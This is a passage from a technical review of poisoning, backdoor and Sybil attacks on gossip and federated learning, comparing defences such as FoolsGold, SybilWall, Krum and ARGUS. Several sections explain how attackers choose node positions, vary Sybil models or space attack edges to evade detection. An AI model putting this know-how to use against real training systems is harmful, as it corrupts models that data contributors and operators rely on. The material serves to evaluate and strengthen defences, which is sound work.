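| Core-periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Geometric | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

On scale-free networks, choosing the malicious nodes by exposure tripled the success rate compared with choosing them at random. Each figure is an average of only five runs, but the 95% confidence intervals are well separated, at 12% to 28% for random placement and 49% to 70% for placement by exposure. On the ring of cliques and the dragonfly network, the intervals for these two rules overlap.

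Placement mattered less for a cruder attack, in which the malicious nodes added the same large error to their models every round. On scale-free networks, the attack reduced accuracy by 14.1 percentage points with random placement and by 20.5 with placement by exposure. This is likely because a backdoor is a small change to a model and can fade if it starts in a remote part of the network, while a large error does damage from almost anywhere.

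### Why hubs suit some networks and distance suits others

Choosing the nodes with the most links works well on scale-free and core-periphery networks because most nodes there have few links and little influence, and a random choice usually lands on one of them. Spreading the malicious nodes out can have the same problem, since the nodes farthest from one another are often at the edge of the network.

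Syros and colleagues also found that attacking from well-connected nodes helps, but only temporarily. They made three nodes out of 60 malicious (5%), poisoned half of those nodes' data and magnified their updates tenfold. In their standard test, on a network with an average of 12 neighbours per node, they compared choosing the malicious nodes at random with choosing them by several measures of importance, including degree and PageRank, which is high for nodes that other important nodes link to. When the models' accuracy on clean data had reached the low 90s, attacks from nodes chosen by degree or PageRank were about twice as successful as attacks from random nodes. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked very well wherever the malicious nodes were.

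The network probably explains much of this. The average distance between two nodes was only 1.9 hops, so poison from any position could soon reach every node, and the magnified updates made the poison stronger. The networks that Gabrielli and Tolomei used had far fewer links, and training lasted only 30 rounds, so it was harder for an attacker to make up for a poor starting position.

Syros and colleagues also conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable, because of their hubs. But their scale-free network averaged 19.2 links per node, compared with 12 for the standard network and 5.5 for a network with random links. The extra links may explain some of the difference in vulnerability.

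On geometric networks, the best-connected nodes tend to sit together in the most crowded part of the square, so an attacker that chooses them poisons the same neighbourhood repeatedly and barely reaches the rest. Piaseczny and colleagues saw this in networks of 25 nodes, five of them malicious, with an attack meant to lower accuracy in general. Their rule gives each node a region made up of the nodes closest to it, and picks malicious nodes whose regions overlap as little as possible. On sparse geometric networks, final accuracy was 20.6% with this rule, 21.4% with random placement, and 34.3% when the attacker chose nodes by eigenvector centrality, a measure related to PageRank. Accuracy also fell sooner with the rule than with random placement, reaching its lowest point after about 60 rounds of a 100-round run.

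The order changed on other networks. Piaseczny and colleagues found little difference between the rules when links were placed at random, because nodes in such networks have similar degrees and short paths connect most of them. On sparse scale-free networks, the centrality rule did the most damage, leaving a final accuracy of 19.3%. On denser ones, random placement was most effective at medium density and spread-out placement at the highest. A hybrid rule, which starts with spread-out positions and sometimes moves an attacker to a more central neighbour, was among the most effective in most settings. The gaps between rules generally narrowed when the data were non-i.i.d.

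Distance alone is a weak guide to placement, even on geometric networks. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests on these networks, spread-out placement reached 35.6%, only slightly above random placement and well below the 48.9% for placement by exposure. This matters for SybilWall, because Werthenbach and Pouwelse also used geometric networks and distance-based placement. K-medoids is somewhat better than pure separation because it favours central positions within each group of nodes, but it ignores the weights through which poison travels.

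### Corrupting existing nodes and adding new ones

In these placement studies, the attacker takes over existing nodes, whereas a Sybil attacker adds new ones. When an attacker corrupts a node, the node's links stay the same, but the network loses an honest participant and its clean data. Sybils leave all honest nodes in place and create their own links, which changes the mixing matrix. Gabrielli and Tolomei explicitly assume that the attacker cannot alter the network. Syros and colleagues suggest that an attacker could obtain its malicious nodes through a Sybil attack, but a new identity would not start with a hub's connections.

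This weakens the advantage of hubs. If an attacker takes over a hub with 19 less-connected neighbours, each neighbour gives the hub's model a weight of 1/20, which adds up to 19/20 of a model per round. If the attacker instead links a new Sybil to the same hub, the hub has 20 neighbours and gives the Sybil a weight of only 1/21. A node with four honest neighbours would give the Sybil 1/6. The hub can pass poison to more nodes, but it takes in much less of it. A cap on connections limits the effect of hubs further because it prevents both honest nodes and Sybils from becoming large hubs.

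The benefit of keeping attackers apart applies more directly to Sybils. Two Sybils attached to the same part of the network still waste influence on each other and on the same honest nodes, and they are easier to compare with each other. The exposure measure also applies if the tester adds the Sybils and their attack edges to the mixing matrix before calculating the score.

Some earlier tests are closer to a Sybil attack. Gabrielli and Tolomei note that ClippedGossip, a defence that limits how far a neighbour's model can shift a node's own model, was tested partly on networks with extra malicious nodes attached to randomly chosen honest ones. They also describe an experiment from *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) in which every node has four malicious neighbours, equivalent to an attack edge density of 4. But the attackers in that experiment are stronger than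 SybilWall's because they can send a different model to each neighbour.

The attacker's freedom to choose links also affects defences in which neighbours check one another. In ARGUS, a node rejects a suspect neighbour's model only if enough of that neighbour's other neighbours have found the same trigger. Biswas and colleagues therefore assume that every node, including a malicious one, has a minimum number of honest neighbours. If the attacker corrupts existing nodes, whether this assumption holds depends largely on the network. With Sybils, the attacker chooses the neighbours, and if it linked a Sybil to only one honest node, that node would have no other honest neighbour of the Sybil to consult.

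How much the attacker knows about the network also matters. K-medoids and the exposure measure both need a complete map of it. Bouchiha and colleagues assume that attackers know only what they observe locally, while Syros and colleagues tested an attacker that could see a fifth of the nodes. With i.i.d. data, its backdoor was less successful during training but reached 98% by the end, compared with 99% for an attacker that saw the whole network. A map can also go out of date. When Piaseczny and colleagues made nodes and links fail after the attacker had chosen its positions, random placement lowered final accuracy the most on scale-free networks in all but the mildest setting.

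The main danger in evaluating a defence is that a convenient placement of malicious nodes makes it look stronger than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei showed this with BALANCE, a defence in which a node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own. They ran a backdoor attack on two 20-node networks from the original evaluation, each with four malicious nodes. With the original placement, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of marked pictures on a network with random links and on 16.0% on a ring. Moving the malicious nodes to high-exposure positions raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%.

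A similar test of SybilWall would keep the network and the number of attack edges fixed and vary where the edges go. It would also need to include placements with less than the highest exposure, because the exposure score ignores detection. Two Sybils with high exposure may be close enough for honest nodes to compare their models, while a placement with less exposure could do more damage by keeping the Sybils too far apart for that comparison.

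## Spotting fake identities by comparing models

Sybils that all push a model towards the same error make more similar changes to it than honest nodes with different data do. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, uses this similarity to find Sybils. Fung and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) describes it more fully. In each round, the server compares the participants' contributions and gives little or no weight to any that closely resemble another. This requires no test data on the server and no estimate of how many attackers there are. SybilWall runs an adapted version of FoolsGold at every gossip node.

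### How FoolsGold sets the weights

FoolsGold compares updates. An update is the change that a participant's training makes to the model, that is, the trained model minus the starting model. The server adds up each participant's updates $\Delta_{i,t}$ over all rounds so far:

$$H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$$

It then measures how closely each pair of sums points in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

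$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

The result is 1 for two sums that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The lengths of the sums don't affect the result, so a Sybil cannot disguise its updates by scaling them up or down.

Comparing sums of updates works better than comparing single updates because training uses small random batches of data, which makes every update noisy. Suppose two Sybils' updates share a part of length 1, and each also has an unrelated random part of length 3. In one round, their similarity is 0.1. Over 100 rounds, the shared parts add up to a length of 100, while the random parts partly cancel and reach about 30, so the similarity of the sums is about 0.92. When Fung and colleagues switched off the summing in a test with very noisy updates, FoolsGold failed to stop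 an attack it had previously blocked.

Let $v_i$ be participant $i$'s highest similarity to anyone else. An honest participant can have a high $v_i$ because it happens to resemble a Sybil, for instance if it holds real examples of the class under attack. A pardoning step therefore discounts some of the similarities. Wherever $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, FoolsGold makes the replacement

$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j}$$

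In each pair, only the participant with the lower maximum gets the discount. Two Sybils whose closest match is each other get none.

Each participant's score is one minus its highest remaining similarity:

$$a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$$

The score depends on a participant's highest similarity to any other participant, not the average, so one close match produces a low score, however many other participants there are. FoolsGold then divides all the scores by the largest one, so the most distinctive participant gets a score of 1. Without this step, every participant would be marked down even in a network with no attackers.

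The last adjustment pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 with the logit function:

$$a_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The server sets results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steep the function is, and Fung and colleagues used 1. At that setting, rescaled scores below about 0.38 become 0 and those above about 0.62 become 1. The logit function matters because even very similar Sybils rarely reach a similarity of exactly 1, so without it each could keep a small weight. In one test with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients, a weight of 0.02 per Sybil would have given the Sybils a total of about 20, twice the maximum for the honest clients. The attack succeeded when the researchers removed the logit function, and FoolsGold blocked it when they put the function back.

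The final scores are the weights with which the server averages the contributions.

### Two Sybils, then one

In this example, a gossip node has three honest neighbours, A, B and C, and two Sybil neighbours whose models are nearly identical. The similarities below are invented, and A's model is more like the Sybils' models than B's or C's is.

| | A | B | C | Sybil 1 | Sybil 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
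| A | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sybil 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.98 |
| Sybil 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.98 | – |

The steps then give these results:

| Step | A | B | C | Sybil 1 | Sybil 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| After pardoning | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
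| One minus that | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pardoning multiplies A's similarity to the Sybils by 0.40/0.98, reducing it from 0.40 to 0.16, so B becomes A's closest match. If the node also gives its own model a weight of 1, it averages four honest models with equal weight.

Without Sybil 2, the closest match for Sybil 1 is A, at 0.4. Their maximums are equal, so neither gets a discount. Sybil 1 scores 0.6, which rescaling raises to 0.67 and the logit function raises to 1. It then has the same weight as the honest neighbours and supplies a fifth of the average. Sybil 1's model has not changed, but the node no longer has Sybil 2's model, the only one that revealed Sybil 1 as fake.

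The Spread Sybil Poisoning attack puts every honest node in this position when the attack edge density is 1.

A lone Sybil can also reduce an honest neighbour's weight. Suppose A's similarity to the Sybils is 0.6 instead of 0.4. With both Sybils present, pardoning raises A's weight from 0.5 to 1. With a single Sybil, pardoning cannot help, and A and the Sybil both end up at 0.21. In a test by Fung and colleagues on network-intrusion data, FoolsGold similarly penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with a lone attacker.

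### SybilWall's two changes

Werthenbach and Pouwelse changed FoolsGold in two ways to suit a node that does its own averaging. First, a node leaves its own model out of the comparison and then adds it to the average with the maximum weight. A server has no such model, but a gossip node can rely on its own because the attacker cannot reach its data or training. If the node included its own model in the comparison, it could lower the weights of both that model and an honest neighbour's because the two are similar.

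With the second change, a node also compares models forwarded from beyond its direct neighbours, but averages only its neighbours' models. A forwarded model can therefore only reduce a neighbour's influence, not gain any itself. In the example with one Sybil, suppose that Sybil 2 is attached to an honest node some hops away, and the nodes in between forward its model to our node. Sybil 1's highest similarity goes back up to 0.98 and its weight drops to 0. Sybil 2 gets no weight either, because it is not a neighbour.

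The assumption that every node has an honest neighbour matters because rescaling raises the highest score to 1, however low it was. If a node's only two neighbours were Sybils with a similarity of 0.98, and it had no other models to compare them with, both would score 0.02 and rescaling would give both full weight.

### Whole models instead of updates

There is a further difference, which gossip learning forces on the design. A FoolsGold server knows the starting point of everyone's training because it sent out the starting model, so it can calculate the updates. In gossip learning, each node starts from its own average, which no other node sees. A neighbour receives the trained model but cannot tell how much of it came from the node's training and how much from the models it had averaged. SybilWall therefore compares model histories, which are running sums of the trained models themselves:

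$$h_i^T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} w_i^t$$

Nodes could publish their starting models too, but a Sybil could invent one. Since an update is the difference between the starting model and the trained one, the Sybil could then make its updates look like almost anything. Werthenbach and Pouwelse consider having nodes reveal their training data so that others can check the starting models by repeating the training, but keeping those data private is the reason for using gossip learning. They also consider having all nodes agree on a common starting model by averaging repeatedly, but the method they discuss works only if every node takes part honestly.

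Comparing whole models makes Sybils harder to tell apart from honest nodes, because honest nodes' models become similar after many rounds of averaging with one another. Suppose each honest model is the sum of a part shared by the whole neighbourhood and an individual part a third as long, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two honest models then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though their individual parts have a similarity of 0.

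Comparing models still detects exact copies. If the attacker sends one model under every name, the Sybils have a similarity of 1, so their score and weight are both 0. But Sybils that differ slightly are much harder to detect. If honest neighbours have a similarity of 0.9, two Sybils with a similarity of 0.94 score 0.06, against 0.10 for the honest nodes. Rescaling raises the Sybils' score to 0.6, which the logit function converts to a weight of 0.9. If the honest similarity were 0, as it might be for updates, the same two Sybils would get no weight.

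The smaller margin can also hurt honest nodes. If two honest neighbours exchange models and reach a similarity of 0.97, while the rest stay at 0.9, both drop to a weight of 0. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that a node's model history depends heavily on what it has averaged in, and that summed updates would represent the node's behaviour better if there were a way to verify them.

### Honest nodes that look alike

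One objection to comparing models is that honest nodes may have similar data. Two hospitals with similar patients, or two phones in the same household, could look like one attacker with two identities. If both lose their weight, the model learns less from the kind of data they share.

Pardoning helps when an honest node resembles a Sybil, but not when two honest nodes are each other's closest match. Rescaling helps if all honest nodes are about equally similar, because it measures each node against the most distinctive one. Fung and colleagues also argue that random batches keep honest updates apart even when the data are alike. They tested five Sybils against ten honest clients, varying each group's data separately from one class per client to an even mix. Attack success stayed at about 1% or less in every combination, for both digits and faces. This is good evidence that Sybils with a common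 goal remain recognisable, but weaker evidence about false alarms, since an attack can fail while some honest clients are also down-weighted.

Rescaling works less well at a gossip node than at a server with many clients, where some are usually distinctive enough to set the standard. A node with a handful of neighbours may have no distinctive ones, and mixing also makes its neighbours' models more alike.

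### Sybils that don't look alike

The attacker may also be able to make its Sybils look different from one another. In *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie (2025) distinguish uniform Sybils, which all send the same model, from diverse Sybils, which generate theirs independently. They argue that FoolsGold and SybilWall work only against uniform Sybils.

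A federated experiment shows that comparing models can end up favouring Sybils. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, divided real hospital records unevenly among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small network to predict which patients would die in hospital. They scored the model by how often it ranked a patient who died above one who survived, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Sybils all sent the same random model, FoolsGold ignored them and kept the score at 0.89, even when they made up 60% of the participants. But when each of five Sybils added its own random variation, the score fell to 0.46. The Sybils were now less alike than the honest hospitals, which had all learned from similar medical patterns, so FoolsGold shifted weight from the hospitals to the Sybils, which had all of it sixteen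 rounds after the attack began.

The attackers in this experiment wanted to wreck the model, and the version of FoolsGold tested lacked an optional feature that compares mainly the parameters that matter most to the model's output. Fung and colleagues' reply is about attackers who want one particular error. They argue that the more such an attacker varies its Sybils' updates, the less those updates serve their common goal. The optional feature exists because the attacker can avoid this trade-off by varying parts of the model that have little effect on the output. In their tests, Sybils with carefully coordinated variation defeated FoolsGold when it compared all parameters equally, but failed when it compared only the most important tenth. Comparing only the top hundredth made honest clients look alike and reduced accuracy.

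Fung and colleagues found that Sybils could still escape detection by coordinating when to send poison, although the attacker then needs more Sybils and has to guess how many. They also limit their claims to Sybils that stay in the system. An attacker that keeps discarding identities and creating new ones never builds up a long history to compare. SybilWall compares all parameters, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse leave picking out the relevant ones to future research.

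### When training every Sybil is affordable

SybilWall assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train each Sybil separately, but FoolsGold does not need this assumption. In a federated system, separate training barely helps the attacker, because all Sybils start from the server's model and learn from the same poisoned data, so their updates still point the same way. In the hospital experiment, Sybils that each trained on records with inverted labels never received more than 4% of the total weight. In gossip learning, Sybils in different parts of the network have different neighbours and therefore start from different averages. If the attacker trains each Sybil from its own average, the whole models may differ considerably even though the poisoned data are the same.

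Werthenbach and Pouwelse say click farms have enough computing power to train a model for each Sybil. For small models, an attacker doesn't need a click farm. The hospital network had 4,225 parameters, and one round of training for one hospital took about five seconds on a computer without a graphics card. At that rate, training the 13 Sybils in SybilWall's default attack would take about a minute per round. The assumption that attackers lack the computing power is much safer for models with billions of parameters, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper.

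Training every Sybil would take an attacker as much work as the same number of honest nodes do, which would limit the size of an attack but wouldn't help a node recognise one. Werthenbach and Pouwelse expect that switching to summed updates would make the assumption unnecessary, but this leads back to the problem of verifying starting points.

### Krum and the median

Older defences instead look for models that differ from the rest, on the assumption that honest models are alike and poisoned ones are unusual. The element-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. Krum selects one whole model out of $n$. Each model's score is the sum of its squared distances to the $n-f-2$ models closest to it, and Krum picks the model with the lowest score. Here $f$ is the number of attackers that Krum should withstand, and $n$ must be greater than $2f+2$.

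A gossip node with five neighbours has six models to choose from, including its own, so $f$ can be at most 1 and each score is the sum of the squared distances to the three nearest models. If two neighbours are identical Sybils, and the honest data are so varied that every other pair of models has a squared distance of 1, an honest model scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and a Sybil scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Krum picks the poisoned model, although the Sybils supply only two of the six, because it favours models that closely match others, whereas FoolsGold penalises them.

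Fung and colleagues tested this weakness on their federated digit reader, with each honest client holding examples of only one digit. They tried Multi-Krum, which removes the models with the worst scores and averages the rest, and gave it the true number of Sybils as a setting. It did especially badly because the honest clients' models differed so much that it removed them instead of the Sybils' models. The median also failed as the number of Sybils increased, while FoolsGold resisted the attack even with all nine Sybils.

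Outlier rules can work well against a Sybil minority when honest nodes' data are more alike. Tertulino and colleagues compared how the rules performed against Sybils that trained on real records with inverted labels. The scores below measure how well the final model ranks patients by risk, and a score under 0.5 means it tends to rank them in reverse.

| Rule | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
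| Plain averaging | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When Sybils made up one third of participants, the median and Krum did about as well as FoolsGold. When they made up half, the median and Krum did worse than plain averaging. However, Krum withstood ten Sybils that sent strongly varied random models, while five such Sybils defeated FoolsGold. No single amount of variation defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule is in use can adapt to it.

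In gossip learning, the share that matters is the one among a node's own neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, express this through a bound on how far a rule's output can stray from an average of the honest models. The bound is a multiple $\rho$ of the largest distance between an honest model and that average. For the trimmed mean, a relative of the median that discards the most extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest, $\rho$ grows in proportion to

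$$\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the highest share of poisoned models that any honest node receives, counting its own model in the total. With one Sybil among six models this fraction is 0.25, with two it is 1, and with three there is no bound at all. The bound also widens as honest models move apart, so non-i.i.d. data loosen it even when $\delta$ is small.

Outlier rules can do more harm than the attack. Peng and colleagues trained digit classifiers on ten nodes that each held images of a single digit, with false labels on one node. On one of the two networks they tried, five robust rules were all less accurate than plain averaging. If only one node has pictures of 4s, a rule that discards its model as unusual also discards what the network could have learned about 4s. The comparison covers only overall accuracy with a single attacker, so it isn't evidence that plain averaging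 would withstand Sybils trying to plant a specific error.

FoolsGold can be combined with an outlier rule, so that the defence covers both groups of Sybils and lone attackers. Fung and colleagues paired FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, set to withstand one attacker, and tested them against two simultaneous attacks, one by five Sybils and one by a single client sending a heavily magnified update. The combination stopped both attacks, which neither defence could do alone. A gossip node with one Sybil neighbour could use an outlier rule in the same way, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried several such additions to SybilWall. But their Sybils train normally and send models of ordinary size, so with non-i.i.d. data a lone Sybil's model may be no more of an outlier than an honest neighbour's.

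## Forwarding models over a limited number of hops

In SybilWall, every node passes on other nodes' model histories along with its own, so that a node with only one Sybil neighbour may receive another Sybil's history to compare with that neighbour's.

### One round of SybilWall's gossip

Each node keeps a database of the histories it has received. In the design by Werthenbach and Pouwelse, an entry has five parts:

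$$\langle p,\, h,\, r,\, d,\, f \rangle$$

Here $p$ is the node that produced the history, $h$ is the history, $r$ is the round it dates from, $d$ is the number of hops it has travelled, and $f$ is the neighbour that supplied it. A history that comes straight from its producer has travelled one hop.

After training, a node prepares a separate message for each neighbour. It first filters its database, leaving out its own history, the neighbour's history and anything that this neighbour supplied. From the remaining entries it draws one at random, with a weight that depends on the distance travelled:

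$$P(d) = \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

The $\lambda$ in front is the same for every entry and cancels out, so only $e^{-\lambda d}$ affects the draw. The default gossip decay is $\lambda = 0.8$.

The message contains the sender's history and round number, with a signature over both. It also contains the drawn entry, with its producer's signature and its distance increased by one. The receiver adds histories from nodes that are new to it and replaces older histories with newer ones. Direct neighbours renew their entries every round, but an entry from farther away stays unchanged until a node draws a newer version.

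Suppose honest nodes A and B are neighbours, A is also connected to Sybil 1, and B is also connected to Sybil 2. In round 20, B receives Sybil 2's history and stores it with a distance of 1. In round 21, B happens to draw that entry for A and sends it on with a distance of 2. A now holds nearly identical histories for Sybil 1 and Sybil 2, so it cuts Sybil 1's weight to zero. In later rounds, A may draw Sybil 2's history for its other neighbours, but not for B, which supplied it.

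The message does not include the sender's trained model, because the receiver can work it out. A history is a running sum, so the latest model is the difference between two successive histories:

$$w_i^T = h_i^T - h_i^{T-1}$$

If the sum for one parameter was 5.10 last round and is 5.40 now, the parameter's current value is 0.30. Leaving out the model reduces each message from three model-sized items to two. However, a node returning from downtime must sit out an extra round until it has two successive histories from its neighbours.

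Nodes send histories without being asked. Werthenbach and Pouwelse considered letting nodes request histories from distant nodes instead, but many devices are on private networks that outsiders cannot reach. Requests would also let an attacker easily manipulate its Sybils' histories to look more varied.

### A soft limit on distance

SybilWall does not limit how many hops an entry can travel. At $\lambda = 0.8$, each further hop multiplies an entry's weight by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45, so an entry that has travelled five hops has 4% of the weight of a direct neighbour's. Werthenbach and Pouwelse wanted to prioritise nearby histories because they expected poison from distant Sybils to weaken as it spread.

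The weight applies to each entry separately, however, and there may be many more distant entries than nearby ones. In a network where every node has eight neighbours and there are no short loops, the links branch like a tree. When a node draws an entry for one neighbour, it can choose among its seven other neighbours' histories, 49 from two hops away and 343 from three. The number of entries grows sevenfold per hop while the weight of each falls to 0.45, so the combined weight of all entries at a given distance roughly triples with every hop. Nearby entries have the larger combined weight only if

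$$7e^{-\lambda} < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda > \ln 7 \approx 1.95$$

By contrast, in a flat network such as a large square grid where every node links to the eight nodes around it, there are 8 nodes one hop away, 16 two hops away and 24 three hops away. There are twice as many entries from two hops away as from one, but each has 0.45 times the weight, so their combined weight is 0.9 times as large. Entries from farther away have even less combined weight at each distance. The table compares the two networks for a database that holds every history from up to three hops away.

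| Distance | Weight per entry, relative to one hop | Share of draws, tree-like network | Share of draws, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 1 | 7.1% | 39.9% |
| 2 hops | 0.45 | 22.4% | 35.9% |
| 3 hops | 0.20 | 70.5% | 24.2% |

SybilWall's tests used random geometric networks, which resemble the grid, so the default $\lambda$ probably favoured nearby histories there. It would do so less reliably in an open network where newcomers link to random nodes, because random links produce few short loops. The effect is limited in a small network. For example, a tree-like network of 99 nodes with degree 8 has only 34 nodes left for the third ring, so most draws would come from the second.

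Distant entries also delay nearby ones, since each message has room for only one forwarded history. In the example with A and B, the outcome depends on how soon B draws Sybil 2's entry for A. B draws a given direct neighbour's history for A about once every 23 rounds on the grid, but only about once every 98 rounds in the tree-like network, or three times in a run of 300.

A forwarded history is therefore often out of date when a node uses it. Two Sybils that send the same model as each other every round have identical histories for the same round, but A may compare Sybil 1's sum after 123 rounds with Sybil 2's sum after 100. If the models changed in between, the two sums no longer point in exactly the same direction. Even a small difference can matter when a defence compares whole models, because the margin for telling Sybils from honest nodes is also small.

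### What a hard cap would hide

With a hard cap of $R$ hops, nodes would discard any history that had travelled farther. At $R = 1$, a node compares only its own neighbours, and at $R = 2$ it also includes its neighbours' neighbours. Werthenbach and Pouwelse did not test such a cap, so the results below are calculated from the design.

Suppose honest nodes $x$ and $y$ have a different Sybil each. The history of the Sybil at $y$ takes one hop to reach $y$ and then has to travel from $y$ to $x$. It arrives within the cap only if

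$$\text{dist}(x, y) + 1 \le R$$

If $x$ and $y$ are at least $R$ hops apart, neither sees the other's Sybil. At $R = 2$, a node sees a second Sybil only if one of its honest neighbours is connected to that Sybil.

An attacker that knows the cap can space its attack edges accordingly. On a ten-by-ten grid with links to all surrounding nodes, it can attack 25 honest nodes with a separate Sybil each, and with a cap of two hops none of the 25 will receive a model from a second Sybil. The nodes between them may receive models from several Sybils, but they have no Sybil neighbour whose weight they could cut. A cap of three hops reduces the number of nodes it can attack this way to 16, four hops to nine, and five hops to four. An attacker with more attack edges than the cap allows for has to place some of its Sybils within range of each other, unless it gives several edges to the same Sybil.

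Reusing a Sybil in this way hides it well. In a long ring where every honest node has one attack edge, the attack edge density is 1, and each Sybil can serve eight consecutive nodes. With a cap of two hops, a node sees no further than its neighbours' neighbours, so the middle six of those eight nodes never see a second Sybil. That number falls to four with three hops and to two with four hops. With five hops, every node sees another Sybil.

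A soft limit never hides a pair of Sybils completely, as long as honest nodes form a connected network and keep their entries. But Werthenbach and Pouwelse also suggest that nodes drop outdated histories when the database grows too large. Histories from far away tend to be the oldest, so this rule would often remove them first, in effect imposing an unintended cap on distance.

A hard cap on hops would make the evidence fresher. If B may forward only histories that will have travelled two hops on arrival, it has seven to choose from for A and sends each one every seven rounds on average, in either kind of network. With a cap of three, the wait for a direct neighbour's history is about 13 rounds on the grid and 29 in the tree-like network. A cap therefore brings A histories sooner but from a smaller part of the network, which works better against a dense attack than a sparse one.

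### Asking a suspect's other neighbours

ARGUS, the defence by Biswas and colleagues, has a hard limit of two hops, and nodes forward a reconstructed backdoor trigger instead of a model history. This lets nodes catch a lone attacker, because several honest neighbours can examine the same model and compare what they find.

A node first examines each incoming model on its own. For every class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign pictures from other classes to that class. It uses the model's gradients to find the pixels that matter most, improves the pattern in a few steps, and tests it on a small validation set with at most one picture per class. If the best pattern works on more than half of these pictures, the node flags the model.

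This test produces many false alarms when data are non-i.i.d. A node that holds mostly cat pictures sends a model biased towards "cat", and its neighbours can easily find a pattern that makes the model classify other pictures as cats. But the pattern each neighbour finds depends on its own data, so false triggers look like scattered pixels that are unrelated from one neighbour to the next. If the model has a real backdoor, the neighbours' patterns tend to concentrate in the same place.

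The node therefore requests the results from the suspect's other neighbours, which are two hops away. Each replies with its own pattern or a message that it found nothing suspicious. The node rejects the model if at least $\kappa$ of the returned patterns are similar enough to its own. To compare two patterns, it keeps the strongest 5% of pixels in each and calculates their structural similarity, a standard measure of whether two images have the same layout. Biswas and colleagues set the similarity threshold before training by generating 10,000 pairs of random smooth patterns and choosing a value that only 1% of the pairs exceeded.

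In the experiments, a node treated a neighbour as a suspect after two consecutive rejections and ignored its models for the next three rounds. One more rejection in that time led to permanent exclusion.

ARGUS assumes that nodes know the network out to two hops and that every node has at least $\kappa + 1$ honest neighbours. It also assumes that the attackers share one target class and one trigger, which covers a small patch of the image. The method does not cover backdoors triggered by a natural feature of a scene, or label flipping, which has no trigger.

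Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS on 16 nodes with three neighbours each. The two malicious nodes ignored incoming models and gave false answers when other nodes consulted them. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of an ideal filter that rejects exactly the malicious models. Multi-Krum is the strongest of the older defences they tried.

| Task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Multi-Krum | Attack success, ARGUS | Accuracy, ARGUS | Accuracy, ideal filter |
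|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, very uneven data | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Photographs, uneven data | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 46.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

Biswas and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in attack success from over 70% to below 7%. That is accurate for three of the four tasks, but on the fourth the success rate started at 46.9%.

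The second hop mainly protects accuracy. When nodes rejected every model they had flagged themselves, without consulting other nodes, attack success was also close to zero. But on the most uneven data they rejected 82% of all models, and accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with the ideal filter. Consulting the suspect's other neighbours cut the rejection rate to 14%.

Moving the trigger to a new position every round weakened the attack. Its success rate was only 49.7% without a defence, and ARGUS still reduced it to 1.7%. Triggers in the centre of the picture did somewhat better than those in a corner, with success rates of 10% to 13% on photographs.

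The defence weakens when too few honest nodes can observe a malicious one. On a ring with two malicious nodes side by side, each had only one honest neighbour, and no other node could confirm that neighbour's suspicions. The backdoor worked on 48.5% of marked pictures at those two honest nodes and on 5.7% elsewhere. In a denser network, an honest node in the same position had two honest neighbours to dilute the poison, and the backdoor worked on 15.8% of marked pictures at that node. Its honest neighbours detected the backdoor in the models it passed on and rejected them.

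ARGUS can therefore stop poison that arrives through an honest node, which SybilWall is not designed to do. However, nodes may permanently exclude an honest neighbour that picked up the backdoor before they caught the attacker. Biswas and colleagues accept this because backdoors last so long that an infected neighbour would keep spreading the one it picked up.

The search for triggers is also slow, because a node has to search once per class for every neighbour. It made rounds 3.7 times as long for handwritten characters and nine times as long for the task with 200 classes. The extra communication was negligible because the patterns are tiny compared with the models.

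In SybilWall's default setting, an attacker could avoid witnesses by giving each Sybil only one attack edge, but it would then need 99 Sybils instead of 13, leaving far more lookalikes for SybilWall to find. Giving each Sybil eight edges means fewer lookalikes, but up to seven witnesses against each one. The two defences have opposite weaknesses, so combining them looks promising, although neither evaluation included the combination.

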